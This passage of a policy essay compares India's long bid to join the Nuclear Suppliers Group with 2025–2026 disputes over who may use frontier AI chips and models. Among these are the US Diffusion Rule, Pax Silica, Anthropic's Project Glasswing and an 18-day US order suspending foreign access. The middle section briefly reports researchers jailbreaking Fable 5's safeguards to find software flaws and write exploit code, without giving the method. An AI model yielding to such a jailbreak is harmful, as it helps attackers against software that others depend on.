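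India had its own reason to avoid a debate on criteria. A former foreign secretary who had worked on the 2008 waiver, quoted by IDSA, called such a debate "a slippery road" because members might reopen the waiver's terms. The advice was that India should protect the waiver and stop pressing for membership if that risk became serious. This was sensible, because the waiver already let India buy reactors and fuel.

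The order of admission also mattered, because whichever of India and Pakistan joined first could veto the other permanently, and neither could expect the other to let it in. China would not admit India without, in effect, opening the way for Pakistan.

### Grossi's nine commitments

After Seoul, the incoming South Korean chair asked Grossi to find a compromise. Members discussed possible criteria in Vienna in November, and on 6 December 2016 Grossi circulated a draft with nine commitments for applicants outside the NPT. The Arms Control Association's *NSG Membership Proposal Would Undermine Nonproliferation* published them. An applicant would:

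- separate its present and future civil nuclear facilities from the rest;
- declare the civil facilities to the IAEA;
- put them under a safeguards agreement;
- bring an additional protocol into force for them;
- keep imported items, and anything derived from them, out of unsafeguarded facilities;
- promise not to conduct any nuclear explosive test;
- describe its plans for supporting the treaty that bans nuclear tests;
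- support disarmament and peaceful uses of nuclear energy;
- join a consensus of all the other members on any later applicant from outside the NPT.

India had already met the first four, and Pakistan had not separated its facilities. The draft therefore came close to describing India, though Grossi wrote it as a general rule.

The draft still posed a serious problem for India, which has always refused to trade its voluntary moratorium on nuclear tests for anything. The Wire's *New Draft Proposal on NSG Membership Unlikely to Please India* (2016) noted that India had recently acknowledged in a side agreement that Japan could suspend nuclear cooperation after an Indian test. But the sixth commitment went further than accepting consequences for a test, because it required India to promise never to conduct one.

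The Arms Control Association, which had opposed the waiver, thought the draft asked far too little of applicants. Every NSG member had signed the test-ban treaty, but an applicant would only have to describe its intentions towards it. Under the draft, a nuclear test "can result in" suspended trade and expulsion, but neither would be automatic. The association also noted that Pakistan could meet all nine commitments and join the group but still need a waiver of its own to import a reactor.

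The last commitment was meant to stop India from vetoing Pakistan's admission, but it would have done little. India would have had to agree only once every other member had agreed, so any one of them could have released India from its promise by holding out, perhaps with India's quiet encouragement. A firmer version would have barred India from voting on Pakistan at all, but Hibbs observes that this would have compromised the consensus rule on a decision of great importance.

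The draft failed. According to Hibbs, one government objected on procedural grounds, and others thought the proposal favoured India over Pakistan.

### The arithmetic of vetoes

A simple calculation gives an idea of how demanding the consensus rule is. Suppose that each member has a 2% chance of blocking an applicant and that each decides independently of the rest. The applicant gets in only if nobody blocks. With the MTCR's 34 members, the chance of that is

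0.98³⁴ ≈ 0.50,

and with the NSG's 48 it is

0.98⁴⁸ ≈ 0.38.

Even an applicant that nearly everyone would accept fails half the time in the smaller group and more often in the larger one. For a 90% chance of entry to the NSG, each member's chance of blocking would have to be about 0.2%. A single determined opponent changes the answer completely:

0.98⁴⁷ × 0 = 0.

A count of supporters therefore tells us little about an application's chances.

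Governments do not decide independently, however. They hear the same arguments, and a sponsor such as the United States can press many of them at once. If all 48 always decided alike, and each had a 2% chance of blocking, India would have a 98% chance of entry. A government's willingness to object also depends on whether others will. The holdouts of 2008 had feared being left alone, but doubtful governments had no such fear in 2016 because China was going to block India anyway. Ireland or New Zealand could raise questions with little damage to its relations with India, or say nothing and let China take the blame.

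The chance of a veto also differs between members and is not independent from one meeting to the next. If an applicant had a new 38% chance of admission at each meeting, it would fail nine times in a row only about 1% of the time. India's application has been pending for ten years, so lasting opposition explains its failure much better than bad luck. Italy's objection was different because India could resolve the grievance behind it, and Italy then stopped objecting.

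### Was it China?

India has joined the MTCR, the Wassenaar Arrangement and the Australia Group, none of which includes China, but not the NSG, where China has a veto. China's membership may explain why the MTCR admitted India and the NSG did not, but the two groups also differed in other ways.

| | MTCR | NSG |
|---|---|---|
| Members deciding on India in June 2016 | 34 | 48 |
| China | Outside the group | A member that opposed any decision on India |
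| NPT membership | Not among the listed considerations | One of the listed factors |
| Other known objections | Italy's, until the marine went home | At least six governments raised criteria or the NPT |
| If nobody acted | India was in after ten days | India stayed out |

None of the three groups that India joined requires compliance with the NPT, and none includes China. Because these two differences from the NSG always occur together, we cannot tell from India's admissions whether China or the treaty kept it out of the NSG.

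The six governments that raised questions in Seoul were Austria, Brazil, Ireland, New Zealand, Switzerland and Turkey. The MTCR's *Chairs' statement on the accession of the Republic of India* (2016) lists all six as members, and each had let India into that group less than three weeks earlier. They had no general objection to India as a partner in export controls. Their doubts therefore concerned the nuclear group and its link to the NPT, which indicates that the treaty mattered to governments other than China.

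China's opposition was enough to keep India out, but it may not have been the only obstacle. It is unclear whether the six would have held out without China. Four of them gave way to American pressure in 2008, and in 2016 most said they wanted criteria, which Grossi then tried to supply. If China had not objected, India would probably have been admitted on something like the nine commitments, provided it could have accepted the one on testing, though this is a guess. Hibbs reports that by 2024 several important suppliers in Europe, North America and the Asia-Pacific did not yet favour admitting India, although some officially supported it in principle.

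### Ten years of waiting

India joined the Wassenaar Arrangement in December 2017 and the Australia Group in January 2018. It hoped that membership of these groups and the MTCR would make its NSG application more credible, but the effect may have been the opposite. An official of an NSG government told Hibbs that "India has been difficult" inside the groups, but gave no details, which the groups' rules keep confidential. Soon after joining the MTCR, India also agreed with Russia to jointly produce a long-range cruise missile, and Western members that had supported its entry criticised the project. An anonymous remark and a single missile project are thin evidence, but they suggest why members might want to watch a newcomer for longer.

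The NSG's public statements hardly changed after Seoul. The Wire reported that at the 2019 plenary, members again "noted" their discussions on states outside the NPT and the pending requests. Relations between China and India had improved by then, but China's position had not changed. Jordan and Namibia have also applied, and Hibbs counted no membership decisions between 2018 and late 2024. Because Jordan and Namibia are parties to the NPT, the dispute over India and Pakistan cannot be a direct reason to refuse them, though it may have made members reluctant to discuss expansion at all.

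In July 2025 the Indian government told parliament that its application was still under consideration. According to *India's Application for Membership to the NSG* (Department of Atomic Energy, 2025), no member explicitly opposed India, but some had raised procedural objections "ostensibly" because it was outside the NPT. India had no plan to sign the treaty in order to join. South Africa issued the *Chair's Statement, Plenary Meeting of the Nuclear Suppliers Group* (Department of International Relations and Cooperation, 2025) the same month, after the plenary in Cape Town. The statement did not mention India, Pakistan or new members.

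The group's report to the NPT review conference in May 2026 did not mention applications either. *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi* (Tropepi, 2026) covers four years of work on control lists, industry workshops and outreach. India continues to collect endorsements. When Modi visited Slovakia in June 2026, the two governments' joint statement noted Slovakia's "constructive approach" to Indian membership, according to India Gazette's *Slovakia reaffirms constructive approach for India Nuclear Suppliers Group membership*.

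American officials told Hibbs that India's interest in early admission receded between 2017 and 2021, and that India did not strongly urge the Biden administration to take the matter up again. Membership would give India prestige and a veto over future rules like the one of 2011, but it would add little to India's nuclear trade, which the waiver already permits.

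## 2025 and 2026: who gets access to frontier AI

While India's nuclear application waited, governments began to argue over who could buy advanced AI chips and who could use the most capable models. States still have no AI club in which to decide these questions jointly. But since January 2025 the United States has written and abandoned worldwide rules for chip exports, formed a coalition on AI supply chains, and blocked foreign use of two American models for 18 days. China has founded an international AI organisation with 28 other countries.

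### Three tiers of chip buyers

The Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office. The rule would have required exporters to get a US licence for many large shipments of specialised AI chips, on terms that depended on the buyer's country. Companies need thousands of these chips to train and run a large model, and American firms design most of them.

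Eighteen allies and partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, could buy with few limits. Some two dozen countries under American arms embargoes, among them China and Russia, could buy essentially nothing. The rest of the world, including India, Israel, Poland and Switzerland, fell into a middle tier with a ceiling for each country. The Commerce Department set that ceiling at 790 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of computing power, for 2025 to 2027. Nvidia's H100, then a standard AI chip, rates about 15,800 units, so a middle-tier country could import about

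790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 chips

over three years. One American company, xAI, had already put about twice that number in a single data centre in Memphis.

Middle-tier countries and their companies could gain more access. Small orders did not count towards a country's ceiling, and a company that met American security standards could apply for a much higher limit of its own. A government that brought its export controls into line with Washington's could negotiate to double its country's ceiling. But the United States alone decided which countries belonged in the top tier.

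The rule also covered some model weights (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run a copy of the model.

Nvidia called the rule misguided and argued that it would weaken American companies abroad. The European Commission objected because only ten of the EU's 27 members were in the top tier. President Donald Trump's administration dropped the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of it, citing damage to relations with "second-tier" countries as one reason. *India Signs the Pax Silica* (Bhandari 2026) describes the rule as rescinded. Mayer Brown, a law firm, refers to a policy of not enforcing it, which may mean that the rule had not been formally repealed by June 2026.

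### India joins Pax Silica

Pax Silica is a US-led coalition on the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. The State Department launched it in Washington on 12 December 2025. India did not sign the founding declaration or take part in the meeting, and Indian commentators worried that the country had missed a chance to shape the chip trade. Some called the group a "club" whose members could control chokepoints.

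In January 2026 the American ambassador, Sergio Gor, said that India would receive an invitation. On 20 February a senior Indian official, S. Krishnan, signed the declaration at India's AI summit in New Delhi. The two countries had recently concluded an interim trade deal. Roy (2026), in *India joins U.S. ‘Pax Silica’ semiconductor alliance easing tariff and energy tensions*, reported the signing as part of a wider improvement in relations. Bhandari thinks the deal's strict rules of origin, which determine what counts as an Indian product, will also help India look trustworthy. The timing suggests the trade deal made India's entry easier, but neither Roy nor Bhandari describes it as a condition.

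By signing, India gained a place in the coalition's meetings and a share in its projects. One aim of the declaration is to give "trusted partners" access to the whole range of AI technology, and as of March 2026 it carried no licensing requirement. This was a large change from the Diffusion Rule, but it was only an aim. Bhandari wrote that the details were still missing and that the United States should assure its partners that it would not withdraw technology arbitrarily. India had good reason to want that assurance because the computing power it offers its developers comes from Nvidia and Google chips.

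Members of the coalition signed a further declaration in San Francisco on 15 November 2026. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* lists India among ten signatories, although EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord*, citing the Financial Times, counts nine. The signatories agreed on definitions of the technology and infrastructure that need protection and planned five working groups. This is the closest any group of states has come to a supplier group for AI, but the signatories accepted no treaty obligations or export restrictions, and each government will decide for itself what to do next.

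### Eighteen days in June

Until June 2026, the American company Anthropic largely decided for itself which foreigners could use its strongest model. In April, through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, which is unusually good at finding software flaws, so that they could fix the flaws before attackers found them. On 2 June, after consulting the US government, the company added about 150 organisations based in more than 15 countries, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* cites a Financial Times list that includes India, Japan, South Korea and seven EU members.

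Anthropic chose the customers itself, rather than under an agreement between governments. It looked for organisations whose software many others depend on, and each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

On 9 June Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was only for Glasswing partners.

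Three days later, at 5.21 p.m. on a Friday, Anthropic received an order from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick not to give foreign nationals access to either model, anywhere in the world, without a government licence. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which is based on a Bloomberg report. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced the same day that the company was shutting off both models for everyone to be sure of complying. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), posted at the end of the month. Its other models remained available, presumably including Mythos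 Preview.

Lutnick did not give detailed reasons. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited a flaw. Anthropic replied that this was routine defensive work. When it tested weaker models, several of them, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and all of them could write the same exploit.

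Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, and its tests covered only what the Amazon researchers had reported. But if Anthropic was right, foreigners could already get the disputed ability elsewhere, and the order mainly deprived them of the model's other uses.

The jailbreak also does not explain why Lutnick singled out foreigners, since an American criminal could use it just as easily. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) mentions a second worry that explains this better. American officials thought Mythos had reached partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company.

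The legal basis was new. Lutnick relied on powers over emerging technologies and over exports that might help foreign military intelligence. The Diffusion Rule would have controlled the export of weights, but the department now treated the use of a model over the internet as an export, even though the weights stayed on computers that the company controlled or rented. Mayer Brown points out that the department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export, and that Congress was still considering a bill to control such use. A customer with employees in Canada sued.

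Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed Lutnick's order and did not have to, S&P Global (2026) reported. The government did not publish the order, according to Just Security, so foreign users learned about it from the company and the press.

Anthropic could formally seek an exception by requesting a licence. A foreign government that wanted the model had to persuade the company to apply or lobby Washington directly.

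The department retreated in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners", more than 100 American institutions on an attached list, to use Mythos 5, and this included their foreign employees. A French engineer at one of these institutions could therefore use the model, but a French company could not. The same day, at the administration's request, OpenAI released its new model GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners.

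On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both Anthropic models, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. The model had been unavailable for 18 days, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

Anthropic had met the immediate complaint with a new filter that blocked the reported jailbreak in more than 99% of cases, at the cost of refusing more harmless coding requests. It also published four commitments:

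- to give government evaluators early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security;
- to tell the government quickly about serious jailbreaks and misuse;
- to devote staff and computing power to joint research;
- to help write a voluntary security standard for the industry.

These commitments look like Anthropic's side of a bargain to lift the order, though this is an interpretation and neither side called it a bargain. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the department dropped the licence requirement after the company agreed to security commitments. Anthropic does not call them conditions and describes some of them as a continuation of earlier work. But *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that officials had told the company the restrictions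 would end once it had dealt with the government's concerns. Lutnick's letter of 26 June also mentioned Anthropic's promise to work with the government on standards and releases.

If so, the bargain was between a company and its own government. Foreign Glasswing partners waited longest for Mythos 5. On 30 June, after the export controls had ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on when those partners could have it. Access to both models was back the next day, according to an update that didn't mention foreign partners. The government therefore kept some influence over who received Mythos 5 after the legal requirement ended.

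### "Trusted partners" at the G7

G7 leaders met at Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June, while both models were still offline. Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) cited three diplomatic sources who said the leaders had discussed exempting a limited number of "trusted partners" from the American ban.

The Europeans presented access as a shared interest. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said that European and American financial systems are interconnected, so both sides gain if European companies can use the best models safely. The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026) reports that the heads of several technology companies were present. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, said he had made a forceful appeal of his own, according to Newsday (2026). Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with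 the politics of AI access* calls the "trusted partners" formula a compromise between American restrictions and European pressure.

The G7 leaders did not include the scheme in their joint economic statement, *Leaders' statement for a more balanced durable resilient growth* (2026). They asked finance ministers and central bankers to discuss the opportunities and risks of AI, and cybersecurity experts to share more information. They also called on all countries to "avoid arbitrary export restrictions", but in a passage about energy.

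Washington would have had to approve any exemption from its own order, whatever the other six thought. It lifted the order two weeks later, so exemptions were no longer needed. By then Lutnick had applied the phrase "trusted partners" to a list of American institutions. A White House programme that gives companies early access to new models has the same name, and The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes uncertainty about how it works.

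India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, asked for something broader. He said "Democratic nations should have access to such AI models", according to the Embassy of India, Kathmandu's *English Translation of Prime Minister's statement during the G7 Summit* (2026). He argued that countries need the models to protect critical infrastructure, and that no country is secure in cyberspace unless all countries are.

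That argument supports access for every country, democratic or not. But Modi limited his request to democracies, a test that India could expect to pass and China could not. India had once campaigned at the UN for universal rules on technology transfers. In the speech, Modi did not say who would decide which countries are democracies. He also proposed common standards and testing for AI, citing civil aviation and shipping as fields in which the world had agreed on rules.

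### China founds its own organisation

On the day the summit ended, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, invited all countries to join a global AI cooperation organisation, which China had first proposed in July 2025. He said China was speeding up work on it. Stan (2026), in *China pitches free AI for the developing world*, contrasted the invitation with the G7's discussion of a select list.

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) moved beyond a proposal on 16 July 2026, when representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish it, as reported in Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) names Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil, Venezuela, Ethiopia and Cameroon among the founders.

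The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the signing and told a conference the next day that "Every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). WAICO admits countries more freely than any American arrangement, but its stated purpose is to promote cooperation and make AI "beneficial, safe and fair", not to control chips or models or supply them to members. At the conference, President Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years. Chinese companies already let anyone download many of their models, so countries can use them without joining WAICO.

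### Britain's testers lose and regain early access

Britain's AI Security Institute tests new models for dangerous abilities, and it had examined Fable 5's safeguards before release. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let American officials review new models before the institute tested them. The explanation quoted in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) was "Because they're American companies".

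By 11 October the administration was again allowing developers to share models with the institute before release, according to a Telegraph report relayed by The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Britain had been in the top tier of the Diffusion Rule and belongs to Pax Silica and the G7, so close ties with Washington evidently did not guarantee access.

### Who decides and who can apply

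| Arrangement | Who decides | What it covers | How an outsider can apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule, dropped in May 2025 | The US government | Advanced chips and some model weights | Companies could seek higher limits, and governments could negotiate them |
| Pax Silica | Its members, led by the United States | Cooperation on AI supply chains, with no binding controls | India joined on an American invitation |
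| Project Glasswing | Anthropic, in consultation with the US government | Use of Mythos models | Anthropic selects organisations that meet its requirements |
| June 2026 order, since lifted | The US Commerce Department | Foreign use of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Anthropic could request a licence |
| G7 "trusted partners" idea | In practice, the US government | Foreign use of American frontier models | The leaders announced no procedure |
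| WAICO | Its member governments | Cooperation and governance, with no export controls | China has invited all countries to join |

The Diffusion Rule was the only American arrangement of the period with published limits for each group of countries and published conditions for raising them. Middle-tier governments disliked their ranking, but they could work out from the rule how to improve their position. A foreign company that lost access to Fable 5 in June 2026 had no comparable document to consult.

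How much an outsider loses depends on how far the best models are ahead of cheap or freely available ones. Winter-Levy (2026), in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, calls this gap the "frontier premium". If Anthropic's tests were right, the premium was close to zero for the hacking task that prompted the June order, though it may have been large for other work. Winter-Levy expects the United States to restrict access more aggressively if progress is fast and the gap grows, and expects US allies to lobby for a tiered system that gives at least their government agencies the best models.

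## What the cases suggest for states outside an AI club

A state that wanted a better place in a tiered system would need something to bargain with. Outsiders to the NSG and the MTCR used six means, often several at once, and each failed at least once. The table lists them and the states that could try them if an AI club formed. These lessons rest on only about a dozen bargains. Because the United States had a large part in nearly all of them, the lessons apply best to a club with an American core.

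| Means | Case that supports it | Case against it | Who could use it for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | India's NSG waiver, 2008 | India's NSG application, pending since 2016 | American allies and the United Arab Emirates |
| Market or supply-chain position | Ukraine's entry to the MTCR, 1998 | India, whose reactor market has not won it an NSG seat | The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan |
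| Capability that members cannot undo | India's waiver, which left its arsenal alone | Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons but no waiver | China, or several allies together |
| Early adherence | Brazil, which promised to follow MTCR rules in 1994 and joined in 1995 | India, Jordan and Namibia, adherents still outside the NSG | Australia, Britain and others with AI safety institutes |
| Limited exemption | India's uranium imports since 2008 | The NSG's 2011 rule, which narrowed India's waiver | The other G7 members |
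| Collective protest | The end of the AI Diffusion Rule, in part | The UN resolutions since 2021, which bind no supplier | The EU and the Non-Aligned Movement |

### Sponsors

Every outsider that won entry or an exemption had American support. India has that support but is still outside the NSG, where China also has a veto. Under a consensus rule, a sponsor seems close to necessary but may not be enough.

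A single sponsor could matter more in an AI club. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75%, against 15% for China and 5% for the EU. If the United States supplied most of what the members wanted, an applicant might need only its backing. The United States could also withdraw that backing on its own, as happened in 2026 when British testers lost early access to American models for some weeks.

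The United Arab Emirates has benefited from having the United States as a willing sponsor. A study of national AI strategies by the London think tank Chatham House describes how the country gave up on full technological independence and offered capital, energy and a useful location. In return it became the first foreign partner in Stargate, an American data-centre programme, and gained access to advanced models. The study warns that a junior partner has few options if American priorities change, and advises governments to get written terms on access and suspension. India got written terms in its 123 agreement, but the United States could still end cooperation on a year's notice.

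Some states can court two sponsors. Fortune's *'Everyone is hedging.'* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes Kazakhstan as gaining from both American and Chinese investment while in a "very precarious spot". Competition leads each sponsor to offer more for a country's cooperation. But Chatham House notes that a government mixing American, Chinese and European suppliers may make all three suspicious, especially in defence.

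### A market or a place in the supply chain

Ukraine got easy terms for joining the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1998 because it could stop a turbine from reaching Iran. The prospect of reactor orders helped India get a waiver from the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2008, but it did not get India membership, and American companies have still not sold India a reactor. A promise of future orders may help an outsider most before suppliers can tell whether the orders will come.

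In AI, the valuable positions are mostly in hardware. *The Future's Not Set*, an essay on allied strategy, cites Judith Dada's list in *The Economist*, drawn up after the June 2026 cut-off. The list includes Dutch chip-printing machines, South Korean memory, Japanese chip-making equipment, Canadian and Norwegian energy, German industrial data and British security expertise.

The strength of these positions depends on how long the club would need to find a substitute. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, whereas many countries can offer electricity. Winter-Levy expects such chokepoints to be useful in almost any future, and most useful if AI progress is fast and the best models stay far ahead of the rest.

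However, a chokepoint usually belongs to a company, which can be sold. Chatham House calls Britain's failure to keep the AI laboratory DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014 for more than $500 million, a major strategic loss. A state that uses a chokepoint as a threat also risks serious harm to itself. Taiwan makes many of the world's most advanced chips, but it could hardly stop supplying American customers while counting on American help against China.

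An outsider state takes less risk by offering a new resource than by threatening to withhold one it already supplies. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that a large data centre realistically takes 18 to 24 months to build. A country that could provide a gigawatt of capacity in one to two years could ask an AI company for equal access to its models in return. Leicht thinks companies would like to spread their computing across several countries, partly because of opposition to data centres at home.

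Caffarra (2026), in *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding*, calls this sort of strategy a recipe for further capture. The objection is fair on timing, because the company can cut off the host's access to a model in an afternoon. The host does have some hold over the company, which can't move a finished data centre.

India has less to offer an AI club than it had to offer in 2005. The Tribune's *India’s AI ambition faces structural limits* argues that the country is strong in applications, such as its digital payment system, but has no structural leverage over computing power, standards or binding rules. It adds that joining Pax Silica may improve India's access but make it somewhat less neutral. India would still have a very large number of potential customers.

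### A capability that members cannot undo

An irreversible capability seems to help only a state that somebody already wants as a partner. American supporters of India's waiver could argue that refusing to trade with India had not undone its arsenal. Pakistan's arsenal was just as permanent but brought it no waiver. South Africa did better than Pakistan by dismantling its weapons and giving up its rocket.

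China is the only country outside the American camp that clearly has such a capability in AI. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* judges that mid-sized economies probably face insurmountable barriers to building frontier models alone. Leicht has proposed that allied democracies build them together. Reed, summarising the podcast interview, puts the cost at about $500 billion over four years, or $125 billion a year. A group of rich countries could afford that, but it would take a degree of agreement they have not yet shown.

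An AI capability also becomes obsolete much faster than a nuclear weapon. India could have stopped all weapons research in 1998 and still had a usable deterrent ten years later. A country that matched the best AI models today would be well behind within a year unless it kept spending. Club members could therefore wait for its models to fall behind instead of trying to reverse its progress.

If the members of an AI club thought a capability was dangerous enough, they might act before an outsider acquired it. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without signing the NPT. It treats the creation of a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, by any non-signatory as comparable in danger to a mass thermonuclear exchange. Under such a treaty, a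 state close to creating one would have more reason to expect an attack than a waiver.

### Promising early and settling for less

Brazil's early promise to follow the MTCR's rules helped it join within two years. By 2025 six states had made the equivalent promise to the NSG, but none had become a member. Once a government has promised to follow the rules, members already have much of what they wanted from it. India handled this better by withholding its formal adherence until it was close to getting the NSG waiver.

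Because the rules for AI are still unwritten, states that adhere early have a chance to influence them, which early adherents in the nuclear trade lacked. The United States Studies Centre's *Australia shouldn’t try to build its own frontier AI* advises Australia to help shape the rules of access now. Australia's new AI Safety Institute could help with the technical work of deciding when a model is dangerous enough to block. Offering that help is sensible, but Britain's institute had already done such work for years when the White House moved American reviewers ahead of it.

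A limited exemption may be the most realistic aim for most governments, since they want to use the models more than they want a vote. India's waiver let it import uranium without joining the Nuclear Suppliers Group, but as a non-member it could not block the group's 2011 rule restricting transfers of enrichment and reprocessing technology.

An exemption for AI would be less secure than India's, because a state cannot store access to a model that runs on a company's computers the way India can store imported uranium against a cutoff. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* points to another difficulty. A White House order of June 2026 provides for the US government to preview certain models before any "trusted partner" sees them, and the threshold for selecting those models is classified. A partner with an exemption could not know in advance whether the next model would fall under the rule.

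### Protest and collective bargaining

The Non-Aligned Movement has protested supplier groups for decades, and the General Assembly has backed the complaint four times, but this has not visibly changed which states the NSG admits. Foreign complaints seem to have helped end the AI Diffusion Rule, though Nvidia had also objected, and a new president had little reason to keep a predecessor's policy.

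Protest works better when the protesting states can also withhold something. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that middle powers cannot match American or Chinese AI alone, but can together keep a meaningful choice of technology. *The Future's Not Set* identifies the main danger as the United States picking off allies one by one. The six holdouts in Vienna yielded in much the same way in 2008.

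The columnist Gideon Rachman doubts that middle powers can overcome this. In *The trouble with the middle powers project* (Straits Times, 2026), he warns that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will deepen that dependence. A coalition would have a better chance if its members agreed beforehand to compensate any member the United States punished, which the six in Vienna had not done.

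### Dividing the gains

A simple bargaining model shows how these means work. Suppose that an agreement between an outsider and the club is worth 100 in total. If the talks fail, the outsider can get 40 by other means and the club can get 20. These are their fallbacks. The agreement therefore creates 100 − 40 − 20 = 40 more than they would have without it. If they divide this gain equally, the outsider gets

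40 + 40/2 = 60,

and the club gets the other 40. Now suppose that the outsider's fallback drops to 10. The gain from agreeing rises to 70, and the outsider gets

10 + 70/2 = 45.

The outsider gets 15 points less, even though the agreement is worth as much as before and the outsider never uses its fallback. Under equal division, a party gets half a point less from the bargain for each point its fallback drops.

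A chokepoint raises the outsider's share by making the club's fallback worse. If the outsider can still get 40 alone but its refusal would leave the club with nothing, the outsider's share rises to 40 + 60/2 = 70. If the two fallbacks add up to more than 100, the parties have no reason to agree.

The numbers are invented, and equal division assumes that both sides can wait equally long. A club with many applicants can probably wait longer than any one of them.

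For most countries, the fallback in AI is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long such models took to match the earlier scores of closed models. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found in September that the best open model scored three points below the best closed model on a general index and cost 60% as much.

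A country that can do nearly as well with a free open model has a strong fallback, so a club would have to offer it a good deal to win concessions. If open models fell years behind, or if their makers stopped releasing them, the value of that fallback would drop towards the 10 in the example, and the country might accept inspections or political conditions that it would refuse today.

The size of the gap also depends on the speed of progress. Mozilla estimates that open models trail by about 4.4 months in the length of task they can complete, measured by how long the task would take a person. The best closed models have been doubling that length every 5.5 months. They can therefore handle tasks

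2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74

times as long as the best open ones can. If the closed models began to double twice as fast and the lag stayed at 4.4 months, the ratio would be about 3. An outsider's fallback could get worse without the delay growing by a day. So far the trend favours outsiders on this measure, since open models have been doubling every 3.9 months.

Open models are a weaker fallback where governments care most about security. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimates that the best open model trails the closed frontier by six to seven months in hacking and cyberdefence. A state that relies on open models could therefore have to defend its power grid for months against attackers with a better model.

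The fallback also depends on decisions in Beijing and Washington. Many of the best open models come from Chinese companies, which could stop publishing them, and Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 but decided against it. Running a large model for a whole country also takes advanced chips, which exporters can restrict. A club that included both the United States and China could limit outsiders' access to both the frontier models and the fallback.

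Some American allies could also turn to China openly. *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, urges them to be willing to do this if the United States refuses the access they need for their security. The United States would have to take that threat seriously from a group of chip suppliers, though it would be hard to believe from a country that relies on American troops. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* argues that broad or unpredictable American restrictions could push allies toward China, and that American leverage will last only while the gap in capability is large.

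### Where the comparison fails

The NPT includes a promise of peaceful nuclear technology to its parties, and critics of the NSG have always relied on it. No treaty makes a similar promise about AI, so a state outside an AI club would have no broken promise to cite, just as a country that cannot buy a rocket stage has none. No treaty defines good behaviour in AI either. A country can accept full-scope safeguards and then ask why a supplier still refuses it nuclear technology, but there is nothing comparable it can do to qualify for a frontier model.

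Private companies hold most AI technology. They also built many nuclear reactors, but governments understood reactors well. Segal points out in *The AI Balance of Power* that the ability to develop new models and the knowledge of their strengths and weaknesses lie mainly in the leading laboratories. Newman (2026) goes further in *The table Carney wants a seat at?*, arguing that firms, not states, are writing the rules of AI.

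That claim is too strong after June 2026, when one letter from the US commerce secretary took two of Anthropic's models offline. Still, an outsider can bargain with both companies and governments. Before the letter, Anthropic had chosen foreign organisations to receive access to Mythos. India had no such route to reactor fuel after 1992, because every licensing government in the NSG had agreed to the same rule.

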